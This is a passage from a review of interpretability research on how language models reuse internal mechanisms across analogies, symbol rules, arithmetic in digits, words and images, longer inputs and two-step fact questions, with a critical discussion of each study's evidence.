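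The 2025 search found no stable concept for "next" or "previous". The best head's correlation was 0.16, compared with 0.75 for the verbal relations. In this search, "next" covered both recalling that Tuesday follows Monday and copying whichever item came after a star in the prompt. A model might well use separate mechanisms for these tasks, which could explain why the result seems to conflict with the successor heads that Gould and colleagues found. The search would also have missed any nonlinear representation.

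Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, found a limited form of transfer between lists in Qwen2.5-7B. Shan measured how the model's activity differs between "previous" and "next" for a number from 0 to 15, then added that difference to the model's activity as it answered a question about the next letter, using letters from a to p. If the question is about i, this should move the answer from j towards h. Of 36 planned combinations of symbols, operations and wording, only this switch from "next" to "previous" between numbers and letters, in one wording, passed both rounds of testing. The model made too many errors on most of the others for Shan to test them.

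### Rules with arbitrary symbols

Antonyms depend on what words mean, so a model may have learned them pair by pair. It can't have done so in the main task used by Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Their prompts consist of random tokens that follow the rule ABA or ABB:

```
iac   ^ ilege ^ iac
ptest ^ yi    ^ ptest
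ks    ^ ixe   ^
```

The answer is "ks", and Llama-3.1 70B gets 95 per cent of such problems right. Yang and colleagues propose that it works in three stages:

1. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads attend from the third item of each example to the earlier item that matches it. They pass on that item's position rather than its identity, which gives each item a role, A or B.
2. In middle layers, symbolic induction heads attend from the end of the prompt to the third items and predict the role of the missing one.
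3. In late layers, retrieval heads find the token with that role in the unfinished example and copy it.

They tested the first two stages with pairs of prompts that have the same answer for different reasons. In one prompt the answer is "ks" because the rule is ABA and "ks" comes first, and in the other because the rule is ABB and "ks" comes second. If a head carries the role, patching its activity from the second prompt into the first should push the model towards "ixe", which isn't the answer to either prompt. Patching a small set of heads had this effect. Switching off the most important heads for any stage also quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to near zero, whereas in the controls this happened only after almost all the heads were switched off.

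Two studies provide good evidence that language models represent a relation separately from the objects it relates. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, trained classifiers to recognise rules in one vocabulary ("cat dog dog cat") and tested them in another ("oil pig pig oil"). The classifiers worked best on middle layers, where it was harder to tell which token the model had seen. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) used longer patterns such as ABABCDC and found that removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing the other groups of heads.

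Function-vector heads and symbolic induction heads are largely the same. Yang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.86 between heads' scores on the two measures. This doesn't contradict the results of Opiełka and colleagues, who changed the format rather than the symbols, as Yang and colleagues did. The same heads may work well with new symbols but respond differently to a new format.

Yang and colleagues found the same three stages for letter sequences and for antonyms and synonyms. The heads that mattered for ABA and ABB also tended to matter for letter sequences. For antonyms and synonyms, these correlations were low or negative, which suggests that partly different heads carry out a similar sequence of steps. Of the 13 models they studied, only those in the GPT-2 family, which did badly on the task, lacked clear evidence of all three stages.

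### Lining up two stories

Stories have many characters and events to match, compared with the three positions in an ABA rule. Lee and colleagues tested models on 360 questions, each with a source story, an analogous story and a distractor that shares many nouns with the source. A model answered correctly only if it picked the analogous story with the options in both orders. Gemma-2-9B answered 61 per cent of questions correctly, Qwen2.5-14B 55 per cent and Llama-2-13B 42 per cent. Two independent guesses would both be right 25 per cent of the time.

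To measure how well two stories line up inside the model, they compared the activations for every token in one story with those for every token in the other. Two tokens are a mutual best match if each is the most similar token to the other in its story.

alignment score = mutual best matches / number of tokens in the shorter story

Suppose one story is about water in a house and the other about air in the lungs, and three words from each have these (invented) similarities:

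| | air | lungs | breathe |
|---|---|---|---|
| **water** | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **house** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| **flows** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

"Water" and "air" match each other, and so do "house" and "lungs". "Flows" is closest to "air", but "air" is closer to "water", so "flows" has no match and the score is 2/3.

When the models chose correctly, the source aligned better with the analogous story than with the distractor, especially in the middle layers. When they chose wrongly, the source aligned better with the distractor in most layers. Lee and colleagues didn't test whether changing the alignment would change the choice, so the alignment could be a by-product of the choice.

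The score also tests only part of what structure-mapping theory means by mapping. Mutual best matches are one-to-one by definition, so they can't show that the model itself keeps matches one-to-one. The score also doesn't test parallel connectivity, which requires that if "flows through" matches "fills", the things that flow and fill match too. Donvito and Lieto doubt that language models meet either requirement, since nothing in the models' design rules out many-to-many matches. They cite a test with over 400 scientific analogies, on which GPT-4 and related models often chose structurally wrong completions. So there is evidence that models link corresponding parts of two stories, but not that they build a consistent mapping.

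### What a probe can recover

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations. Lee and colleagues' probes told analogous stories from distractors with an average accuracy of 82.9 per cent in layers 20 to 30 of Qwen2.5-14B, although the model often chose the wrong story. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, compared probes with prompting directly on two kinds of parallel. Narrative parallels are stories that illustrate the same proverb. Rhetorical parallels are phrases with a similar form in Augustine's Latin sermons, such as "strength might be weakened" and "health might be wounded". Their main score is 1 when every true match ranks above all the other candidates:

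| Method | Narrative | Rhetorical |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on a Llama 3 model with 1 billion weights | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Prompting the same size of model | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Prompting GPT-5.2 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Prompting Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Distance between phrases, with no language model | – | 0.98 |

The last row suggests that the gap between 0.93 and 0.18 could come from the positions of the phrases, rather than from knowledge that the small model has but can't express. Parallel phrases are usually close together in a sermon, so a probe could do well by detecting where each phrase occurs. Adding the model's activations to the distance between phrases barely changed the score. The prompted models were given the candidates in random order, which removed most of this information about position.

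Probing and prompting gave similar results for stories, mainly because both did badly. When prompted, the small model ranked a true match above a false one 49 per cent of the time, which is about chance.

Even a successful probe shows only that a classifier can extract some information from the activations. The model may not use that information, and the information may be about something correlated with the relation, such as distance, rather than the relation itself. Yang and colleagues' patching is stronger evidence because it changed the model's answer in a way that only the role could explain.

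### Altered alphabets

In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3 matched or beat people on several kinds of analogy, including letter puzzles such as "If abc changes to abd, what should ghi change to?" In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West objected that GPT-3 might be reproducing training data, and found that it did worse on unusual variants. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell used shuffled alphabets and alphabets of symbols, after checking that the models could name the letter before or after a given one. GPT-4 did worse the further the alphabet was from its usual order.

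Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) that these puzzles also require counting along an unfamiliar alphabet. When GPT-4 could run code to count, it did about as well as people. GPT-4 may therefore have had the right procedure and failed only at the counting. But this result doesn't show that GPT-4 uses the same internal mechanism for familiar and unfamiliar alphabets, because the code did the counting.

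Opiełka and colleagues examined the internals of Llama-3.1 70B as it attempted such puzzles. Its accuracy fell from 35 per cent with the normal alphabet to zero with the most heavily shuffled ones, and its concept vectors formed a separate group for each task. Because accuracy was low even with the normal alphabet, these results are better evidence of the model's difficulty with the puzzles than of how a capable solver works. The dispute also concerns models that newer ones have long since surpassed.

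### Recalling an analogy without a hint

None of these experiments tests spontaneous retrieval, in which the model would have to recall an earlier case by itself. The prompt always contains the first word pair, the worked examples or both stories.

The closest evidence comes from examples, which are a weaker kind of hint. Wessel (2026), in *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, gave Gemma 2 2B between zero and ten examples of an abstract rule. Accuracy was 17 per cent with one example and 99 per cent with ten, but the leading heads stayed mostly the same. Patching activity from a ten-example prompt into a one-example prompt raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent. The model therefore had most of the mechanism it needed, but one example wasn't enough to make it work reliably. Patching also raised accuracy with no examples from 1 to 56 per cent, but in that case the patch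 had to supply the rule as well.

A test of retrieval would have to put the first case in the training data instead of the prompt. Researchers could train a model on invented stories that each contain an unusual solution, then give it problems with the same structure in other settings, with and without a hint.

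## The same sums in digits and in words

Someone who can work out 44 + 22 can usually also answer "What is forty-four plus twenty-two?", but language models do this less reliably. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same sums in digits and in number words to test whether models do better on the words when they use the same neurons as for digits. The work on months and weekdays had found a shared addition step in one model, but it didn't test whether more sharing goes with better answers.

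The researchers didn't train the models on either format, so their results concern generalisation from one format to another rather than transfer through training.

### Finding circuits from the model's own answers

The models came from six families and had between 0.6 and 32 billion weights. Each of the 2,000 problems adds or subtracts two or three numbers, which have two or three digits each, and half of the problems require carrying. Every problem appeared in four formats, after one solved example in the same format:

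| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Digits | 44 + 22 = |
| English | forty-four plus twenty-two equals |
| Spanish | cuarenta y cuatro más veintidós es igual a |
| Italian | quarantaquattro più ventidue fa |

To find the neurons behind an answer, de Varda and colleagues paired each problem with a flipped version that swaps plus and minus. Suppose a model answers 66 to "44 + 22 =" and 22 to "44 − 22 =". Its preference on either prompt is the log-probability it gives to 66 minus the log-probability it gives to 22. They rescaled this preference to a number, M, that is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the flipped one. They then scored each neuron:

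score = (activity on the original − activity on the flipped prompt) × slope of M

The slope is the rate at which M changes with the neuron's activity on the flipped prompt. The score estimates how much M would rise if only that neuron's activity were changed to its value on the original prompt. This method, attribution patching, is a fast approximation to activation patching. The researchers applied it only to MLP neurons at the last token of the prompt, so their circuits exclude attention heads and all computation at earlier tokens.

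Both answers in the example are correct, but the method works the same way for wrong answers. This matters because the models got most of the sums in words wrong. Scoring neurons by their effect on the correct answer would have found a circuit that could produce that answer, rather than the circuit the model used.

A model's digit circuit is the 1 per cent of neurons with the highest average scores on the digit problems. De Varda and colleagues compared it with the other formats in two ways:

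- Overlap is the Jaccard index of the digit circuit and the top 1 per cent of neurons for another format. Each model has one overlap for each format.
- Loading is the sum of the digit circuit's scores on a single problem. If the circuit had only three neurons, with scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, the loading would be 0.35. We can read this very roughly as the share of the model's preference that comes through the digit circuit.

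### Formats and models

The formats that overlapped most with digits were also the ones that models found easiest:

| Format | Median accuracy | Average overlap with the digit circuit | Approximate share of the digit circuit's neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English | 36.4% | 0.145 | 25% |
| Spanish | 17.9% | 0.078 | 14% |
| Italian | 6.8% | 0.069 | 13% |

Two random circuits, each containing 1 per cent of the neurons, would have an overlap of about 0.005, so even the Italian figure is about 14 times the chance level. The true chance level is higher if important neurons tend to be in the same few layers. Yet about three quarters of the neurons in the digit circuit are missing from the English one.

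It is hard to say whether that overlap is large, because De Varda and colleagues don't report how much two circuits for sums in digits would overlap if they came from different sets of problems. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) makes this comparison for models that rate texts. Two circuits for the same task, each from half of the data, had a Jaccard index of 0.65 to 0.80, while circuits for related tasks had 0.24 to 0.49. Those figures are for connections rather than neurons, so they don't apply directly here.

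The order of the formats was the same in every model, apart from some ties in accuracy between languages. But there are only three formats, and Spanish and Italian have nearly the same overlap despite a large difference in accuracy. The amount of training on each format could also explain both trends. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) found that models do arithmetic better in scripts and formats that are common in their training data. Training on many English sums might make a model better at them and also make it process them more like digits, without the second change causing the first.

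Models with more overlap also tended to be more accurate. The correlation was 0.75 for English (p = 0.003), 0.58 for Spanish (p = 0.04) and 0.47 for Italian (p = 0.10). With only 13 models, these figures are imprecise. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.92 for English and from 0.04 to 0.86 for Spanish. These intervals are calculated as if the models were independent, but four are sizes of Qwen3 and three are Llama models. Model size might also explain the correlation, since larger models might have both more overlap and higher accuracy, and de Varda and colleagues don't report a correlation adjusted for size.

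### Single problems

Comparing problems within one model and one format avoids several of these issues, because the model's size and training don't vary. Models were more likely to answer correctly on problems with a higher loading. The median correlation was 0.38 in English, 0.32 in Spanish and 0.29 in Italian, and the correlation was significant in 12, 11 and 9 of the 13 models respectively. A correlation of 0.38 accounts for only about 14 per cent of the variation in correctness. Some of that may reflect difficulty, since a sum with three long numbers might engage the circuit less and also be harder to get right. The researchers don't report a control for this.

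When loading was low, accuracy was close to zero. Accuracy rose with loading, but models still got many high-loading problems wrong. De Varda and colleagues conclude that low loading predicts failure more reliably than high loading predicts success. A model could engage the digit circuit and still fail if, for example, it misread "setenta" (70) as "sesenta" (60) and then added correctly, or found the right sum but failed to put it into words. Llama-3.1-8B made errors like the second kind with months, often computing the sum correctly but naming the wrong month.

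Part of this asymmetry comes from the difficulty of the formats. The median model gets 93 per cent of the Italian problems wrong, so a rule that always predicted failure would be right 93 per cent of the time. De Varda and colleagues also found that the outcome becomes less certain as loading increases, but this must happen when accuracy rises from zero towards 50 per cent, because a yes-or-no outcome is least certain at 50 per cent. The near-zero accuracy at low loading is more informative in English, where the median model gets over a third of the problems right.

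The researchers also tested whether the digit circuit is special in Llama-3.1-8B. For each format, they chose 1,600 problems that the model got right and 400 that it got wrong. A circuit from any format then predicted correctness in every other format. Digit circuits had correlations of 0.30 to 0.38 with correctness in words, and word circuits had correlations of 0.26 to 0.28 with correctness in digits. Digits are therefore a convenient starting point mainly because models usually solve digit problems correctly. A circuit from the 400 digit problems that the model got wrong barely predicted correctness in words, with correlations between −0.05 and 0.11, but it also came from fewer problems than the others.

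### Probes and the model's uncertainty

Loading is useful for prediction only if it adds to what simpler methods provide. De Varda and colleagues compared it with four of them in Llama-3.1-8B. Two were probes that they trained on separate digit problems to predict whether the model would be right. The others measured the model's confidence, either by the average log-probability of its answer or by the entropy of its next-token probabilities just before it answers. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The table shows how much of the variation in correctness they attributed to loading and to entropy when all five predictors were in the analysis:

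| Format | Loading | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0% | 11.9% |
| Spanish | 5.3% | 20.4% |
| Italian | 6.0% | 11.1% |

Loading did at least as well as either probe in all three languages, but the probes were trained only on sums in digits, so a probe trained on sums in words might do better. Entropy predicted about as well as loading in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. Neither measure requires the correct answers, and entropy is simpler to compute, so it is the better starting point for someone who only wants to know which answers to distrust. Loading did improve the prediction in every language, though, and it also links the errors to particular neurons.

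### What happens when researchers change the activity

Attribution scores are estimates, so de Varda and colleagues also made the replacements directly in all 13 models. While a model read the flipped problem, they set the neurons in its digit circuit to their activity on the original problem, and measured how much of the original preference this restored. Models tended to be right on the problems where this patching restored more. The correlation was positive in 35 of 38 combinations of model and format, and significant in 32. It was much weaker when they patched the same number of randomly chosen neurons in each layer.

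The neurons causally affect which answer the model prefers, but that effect is only correlated with correct answers. The patch only shifts the model between two answers it has already given, and both may be wrong. To show that using the digit circuit causes correct answers, researchers would have to make a model use it on a sum it gets wrong in words, then see whether the answer becomes right.

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, came closer to this test. They gave three Llama models the four basic operations as symbols, Python code and short word problems. Within each format, they looked for the neurons that mattered most at the last token in the later layers, using only problems the model had solved. They then kept the neurons found in all three formats.

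In Llama-3-8B, these shared neurons could almost entirely replace the full later MLP blocks in addition and subtraction when the attention heads and earlier layers were left intact. Removing them harmed performance far more than removing the same number of random neurons. This is causal evidence that all three formats depend on some of the same neurons.

Naganna and colleagues next took problems the model solved as code or in words but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97 per cent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 per cent of those in multiplication, while copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They argue that most such failures happen because a shared circuit is in the wrong state, not because the model uses a separate circuit.

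The patches may have corrected errors by delivering a finished answer instead of repairing the calculation, because they covered neurons from layer 16 onwards and a probe could usually decode the answer from the last token by layer 19. In that case, the model must store the answer in a compatible way in both formats, but it could still reach it by different steps. A stronger test would copy only the numbers to be added and leave the model to add them. The patches also went from words to symbols, whereas the models in de Varda and colleagues' study mostly failed on words.

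The shared neurons didn't always have the same function, either. Naganna and colleagues classified each neuron by the patterns it responded to, such as a result in a certain range or one that leaves a certain remainder. On average, only 30.6 per cent of the shared neurons had exactly the same classification in all three formats, though most classifications overlapped considerably. There is better evidence of a single procedure for the 28 addition neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, because Feucht and colleagues worked out much of what those neurons compute.

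### Similar input or similar calculation

A model might use the same circuit for two formats because the inputs look alike, rather than because they require the same calculation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, separated these explanations in five models. In one task, the model calculates the answer to an expression such as "2 * 1 + 3". In another, it does the same for an expression in words, such as "two times one plus three". In a third, it sees the expression in digits but only has to write it out in words. If circuits were similar because the inputs looked alike, the first and third tasks should have the most similar circuits.

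For each task, the researchers kept the 2.5 per cent of connections with the largest estimated effects, then tested how well that circuit performed the other tasks. The table gives the faithfulness of several circuits on sums in digits:

| Task the circuit came from | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Sums in number words | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| School word problems | 0.61 | 0.60 |
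| Spelling out a sum in digits | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Making a verb agree with its subject | 0.23 | 0.24 |

The number-word circuit did about as well as the digit task's own circuit, and the spelling circuit did worse, so similar input alone doesn't explain the similarity between the digit and number-word circuits. The spelling circuit still kept 70 to 80 per cent of the digit circuit's faithfulness. Because circuit size was fixed at 2.5 per cent, it may have included connections that spelling doesn't need. When Kisako and colleagues kept only as many connections as each task required in Qwen3-8B, the spelling circuits transferred less well to sums.

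The wording of the prompts could also contribute, because both kinds of sum begin with "The answer to" and the spelling task doesn't. But the reverse task, turning words into digits, begins differently from all of these, and its circuit was almost as good at spelling out sums as the spelling circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* compared five pairs of addition tasks in Llama-3.1-8B that kept the digits but changed the wording or the number of terms. In three pairs, each circuit worked on the other task. In the other two, only one circuit did.

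Similar structure wasn't enough for models to share a mechanism, either. Kisako and colleagues asked models which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first, and which word heads the innermost phrase of "many students study". Both tasks depend on which elements group together. In Llama-3.1-8B, the sentence circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.12 on the expressions, compared with 0.51 for the expressions' own circuit. The expression circuit scored 0.26 on the sentences, compared with 0.75 for the sentences' own circuit. However, the two tasks are only partly isomorphic, and a model that doesn't parse expressions step by step would have little to share between them.

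### Sums in pictures

A picture of "56 + 14" differs more from the typed sum than a version in number words does, because the model has to read the digits from an image. Nikankin and colleagues included typed and pictured sums as one of their five tasks. Qwen2-7B-VL got 99.2 per cent of the typed sums right but only 67.6 per cent of the pictured ones. Gemma-3-12B got 99.0 per cent of the typed sums and 87.5 per cent of the pictured ones right.

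Across the five tasks, after correction for chance, the circuits shared almost no components where the model processes the picture or its text equivalent. They shared 12 per cent where it processes the question and 38 per cent where it produces the answer. Both figures are low, given that the researchers could swap these parts between the circuits with little loss.

Nikankin and colleagues found that, in later layers, the model's activity for a picture becomes more like its activity for the matching text. By then, the model has already passed information from the picture to the question, so they recorded the picture's activity in a later layer and inserted it into an earlier layer on a second run. This raised accuracy on pictures by an average of 4.6 percentage points, which closed about 32 per cent of the accuracy gap between pictures and text.

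The researchers intervened on the activity, so this is causal evidence that the way a model represents a picture limits its accuracy. The same intervention usually improved accuracy less on text, so extra processing alone probably doesn't explain the gain. But they tried many pairs of layers and reported the best, which may exaggerate the improvement. Repeating the intervention generally lowered accuracy.

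*Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar separation for counting. The attention heads for counting in images and those for counting in text didn't overlap in 73.58 per cent of cases.

Separate circuits may not be the main reason for every gap in accuracy between images and text. *Reading, Not Thinking* (2026) tested models on images of written problems, and attributed most of the drop in accuracy to the models' tendency to do less step-by-step reasoning in that format. The researchers then trained a model on images of problems paired with the reasoning it had written for the typed versions. After this training, the model's accuracy on images matched or exceeded its accuracy on text.

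## Training on long problems in one task and testing on another

De Varda and colleagues studied finished models, whereas Cai, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolation by Association* (2025), tested transfer by controlling the training. They trained small transformers on related tasks at the same time, using only short problems for the main task and problems up to twice as long for its partner. They then tested the models on long problems from the main task.

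| Main task | Longest in training | Partner task or tasks | Longest in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers | 16 digits | Add without carrying, and mark the carries | 32 digits |
| Add two numbers | 16 digits | Subtract | 32 digits |
| Add two numbers | 8 digits | Multiply, showing the working | 16 digits |
| Copy a string | 16 characters | Find the character that follows a given piece of the string | 32 characters |
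| Reverse a string and swap upper and lower case | 16 characters | Reverse a string, and swap upper and lower case | 32 characters |
| Trace a search through a maze | 32 nodes | Find the shortest path | 64 nodes |

Few of these tasks are isomorphic. Addition and subtraction come close, because borrowing plays much the same part as carrying. In other groups the main task combines its partners. The networks write numbers backwards, with the units first, so 58 + 67 becomes:

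```
problem                 85 + 76
add without carrying    5 1 0
mark the carries        0 1 1
full sum                5 2 1     (125)
```

Adding the two partial answers digit by digit, modulo 10, gives the full sum.

When Cai and colleagues trained a network on a main task alone, it failed on problems longer than those in its training. When they also trained it on a suitable partner task with longer problems, it could often solve main-task problems up to about the partner's length. They show accuracy as curves rather than exact figures. They trained each combination of tasks five times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights, and the curves differed a lot, with some runs showing little transfer. Even within a run, accuracy on sums of 17 to 32 digits rose and fell during training. Accuracy on longer sums stayed low, so the networks hadn't learned to add numbers of arbitrary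 length.

Long inputs alone didn't produce transfer. It disappeared when addition was paired with a task in the same format that only required copying the first number, and there was also none between copying a string and reversing one. Copying a number is much easier than adding, so an equally hard but unrelated partner would be a better control. It also isn't obvious in advance that copying and reversing are unrelated, since both output the same characters. *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks* (Awasthi et al., 2025) addresses this problem with a method that identifies helpful partner tasks and trains on them too. The method improved performance on longer sequences in tasks such as sorting and reversal.

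Cai and colleagues found similar transfer in SmolLM-360M, a small language model already trained on English and some code. Fine-tuning it on addition together with a related task improved its results on longer sums, while the copying control again didn't. They also fine-tuned versions of the model saved at different points in its original training. After fine-tuning, later versions did better on long sums and long mazes, although the model could do almost no reversed addition beforehand. The model may therefore have learned something reusable from ordinary text, but later versions are better at many things, and the experiment doesn't show what carried over.

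### Similar attention and similar damage

To test whether transfer goes with a shared mechanism, Cai and colleagues compared the two tasks at successive points in training. One measure was the difference in attention patterns: for each head, they added up the differences between the two tasks in how much each position attends to each other position. The other used ablation. They replaced one head's output with its average and recorded how much accuracy fell on each task:

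ablation difference = average over heads of |drop on the main task − drop on the partner task|

If removing a head lowers performance by 40 percentage points on addition and 35 on subtraction, that head's difference of 5 points goes into the average. A low average means the two tasks depend on the same heads to a similar degree.

They compared both measures with the generalisation gap, the average difference in accuracy between the two tasks over a range of lengths. Both measures tended to fall as the gap narrowed in arithmetic tasks, but only the ablation difference did so in string tasks. Two string tasks, such as reversing and copying, may use the same head but require it to attend to different positions, so attention patterns can differ even when the head has a similar function. Neither measure tracked the gap in the control pair, addition and copying.

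This is weaker evidence than it may seem. A network that can't solve long sums has little accuracy to lose, so ablating any head would barely affect its score on them. If it does well on the partner task, the drops on the two tasks will differ for that reason alone. The gap can also narrow because the network gets worse at the partner task. A stronger test would prevent the tasks from sharing heads during training and check whether the transfer disappears.

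### New facts in a two-step question

A network can also have a working mechanism and fail to use it on new material. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, studied questions that require two facts, such as when Barack's wife was born. The network has to recall that Barack's wife is Michelle, then that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle, whom the question never names, is called the bridge entity.

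Ordinary transformers often store both facts and still can't combine them. They tend to retrieve facts in early layers, so "Michelle" becomes available only to later layers, which haven't learned to look up facts from that internal state. He and colleagues therefore used a transformer that applies the same weights repeatedly, so the weights that store facts about Michelle can run again after the network has retrieved her name.

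They trained it on 40,000 facts about 2,000 invented entities. The training data included every fact on its own, but 2,000 of the facts never appeared in a two-step question. The network learned its training examples in about 100,000 training steps, but took more than a million to answer two-step questions reliably when they involved the held-out facts. By then, He and colleagues could read the right bridge entity from its middle layers, which they took as the sign of a two-step circuit.

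They then taught the network 2,000 new facts about the same entities, again one at a time. The training also included 8,000 old facts and two-step questions about those. Here is how the new facts fared, with an invented example of each case:

| New fact | Two-step question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Barack's tutor is Alice | When was Barack's tutor born? | The network finds Alice and can often answer almost at once |
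| Michelle's tutor is Alice | Who is the tutor of Barack's wife? | The network finds Michelle but not her tutor |

The likely reason is that the network learns the new fact from the word "Michelle", but in the two-step question it has to retrieve the fact from its own internal state for Michelle. That state may identify her without giving access to everything the network has learned from the word. A new fact about Barack avoids this problem because both the single question and the two-step question start with his name. He and colleagues didn't test this explanation by replacing the internal state with the one that the word produces, but other results fit it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment in which models learned to write out the intermediate step, which turns the bridge entity back into an ordinary word, and then combined unfamiliar facts with nearly 100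 per cent accuracy. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) reports that a small change to the training data also enabled networks to combine such facts.

The circuit therefore doesn't apply to everything the network knows. He and colleagues argue that the two-step path forms early and that the long later phase connects more facts to it. When they put each held-out fact into training questions in both positions, the network developed the same kind of circuit within 300,000 steps. It then handled new facts about as well as the network trained for over a million steps.

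Another network was trained on questions that used the held-out facts only in the second position. It became about as accurate on the original facts, but without recovering the bridge entity in its middle layers. When it learned new facts, it could recite them but couldn't combine them with old ones, even in the first position. The presence of the circuit therefore distinguished networks that would transfer from one that wouldn't, while accuracy on the original questions did not. But this comparison covers only a few networks of one unusual design, and He and colleagues tried only some of the possible training mixtures.

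### Checking whether an answer came from the usual mechanism

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used known mechanisms to predict which individual answers would be right. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one task, a version of indirect object identification, the model's later layers depend on an internal state that represents "first name" or "second name". They located this state on ordinary English prompts, then replaced the names with those of ancient Chinese poets, written in Chinese.

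Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works like this:

1. The model answers a new prompt, for example by choosing the second poet.
2. The researchers copy the position state from that prompt into several old prompts that the model answers correctly, such as one about Alice and Tom.
3. If the old prompts now produce their second names too, the answer probably came from the usual mechanism, so the method predicts that it is right. If they don't, it predicts an error.

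Value probing takes less compute. The researchers train a classifier to tell "first" from "second" using the position state on familiar prompts. On a new prompt, they use the classifier's confidence to predict whether the model will answer correctly. A state that falls between the two values suggests the model will get the answer wrong.

They compared these methods with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained to separate right from wrong answers using the last token of the prompt. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. These are five of the ten changes they tested, with the best of four confidence measures for each:

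| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe for right answers | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a name; Chinese names | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| Is a price within a range?; new currency sign | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Name a city's country; examples all from one country | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Multiple-choice questions; misleading extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
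| Obey an instruction not to discuss Harry Potter; reworded question | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

Counterfactual simulation was the best method for eight of the ten changes, but it had no such advantage on familiar prompts. On prices, for example, it scored 0.907, while the ordinary probe scored 0.955. A probe can use anything that correlates with right answers in its training data, and some of those correlations no longer hold when the prompts change. Confidence could also do well, depending on how it was measured. On longer Harry Potter passages, one confidence measure scored 0.931 and another 0.626.

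Before using either new method, someone has to propose the steps by which the model solves the task, find where it stores the relevant state, and collect familiar prompts that it answers correctly. Simulation also requires a way to recognise the intended answer in the output, and many extra runs of the model. The advantage was smaller for multiple-choice questions, where the researchers knew only how the model selects an option and not how it works out law or algebra. Both methods also require the new prompt itself, so they can be used to flag a doubtful answer but can't be used to predict whether the mechanism will work on a kind of prompt that no one has tried.

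Predicting how a network will behave on unfamiliar inputs may not always require knowing its mechanism. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), attention patterns on familiar inputs predicted which rule a small network would apply to unfamiliar ones. In one experiment, networks with a particular kind of attention head usually judged new strings of brackets by whether they were properly nested. The patterns were predictive even in networks that didn't rely on them to carry out the rule. A pattern can therefore be a sign of how training went without being part of the mechanism, though it may be a less reliable sign if the training changes.

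### Circuit stability

In *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, Sun (2025) ranked a model's connections by how much each one matters across one group of problems, then did the same for another group. Circuit stability is the average correlation between such rankings. Comparing rankings avoids having to decide which connections belong to a circuit.

Sun divided addition in Gemma-2-2B into 64 groups, according to whether each number had one, two or up to eight digits. At a correlation threshold of 0.4, all the groups were linked, so they had something in common. At 0.6, they split into about five families. Problems with a longer first number were in a different family from those with a longer second number, although swapping the numbers never changes the sum. Accuracy often differed too:

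| Digits in the two numbers | Longer number first | Longer number second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 2 | 79% | 58% |
| 6 and 2 | 70% | 47% |
| 6 and 3 | 63% | 41% |
| 8 and 3 | 34% | 33% |

The last row shows that separate families don't always differ in accuracy. Other results fit the families better. The model got 48 per cent of sums right when both numbers had seven digits, but only 22 per cent when the first had six and the second had seven. A single procedure whose accuracy falls steadily with length wouldn't produce that pattern, though one that often misaligns digits might.

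Low stability isn't always a bad sign. Sun gave another model, phi-1.5, true-or-false expressions with and without brackets. In expressions that contain only "not", brackets make no difference, yet the model's circuits differed and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. The circuits differed there too, but accuracy held up much better. Interpreting the measure therefore requires knowing beforehand which problems should have the same solution. Sun chose the groups by hand and compared them with accuracy, but did not make numerical predictions for untested groups. Two copies of one algorithm in different components also count as unstable. Sun defends this because a model without duplicates is simpler and should generalise better.

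Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested a related idea on 48 image classifiers. They extracted a circuit for each class of object in different styles of picture, such as photographs and sketches, and calculated

alignment = average similarity for the same class − average similarity for different classes

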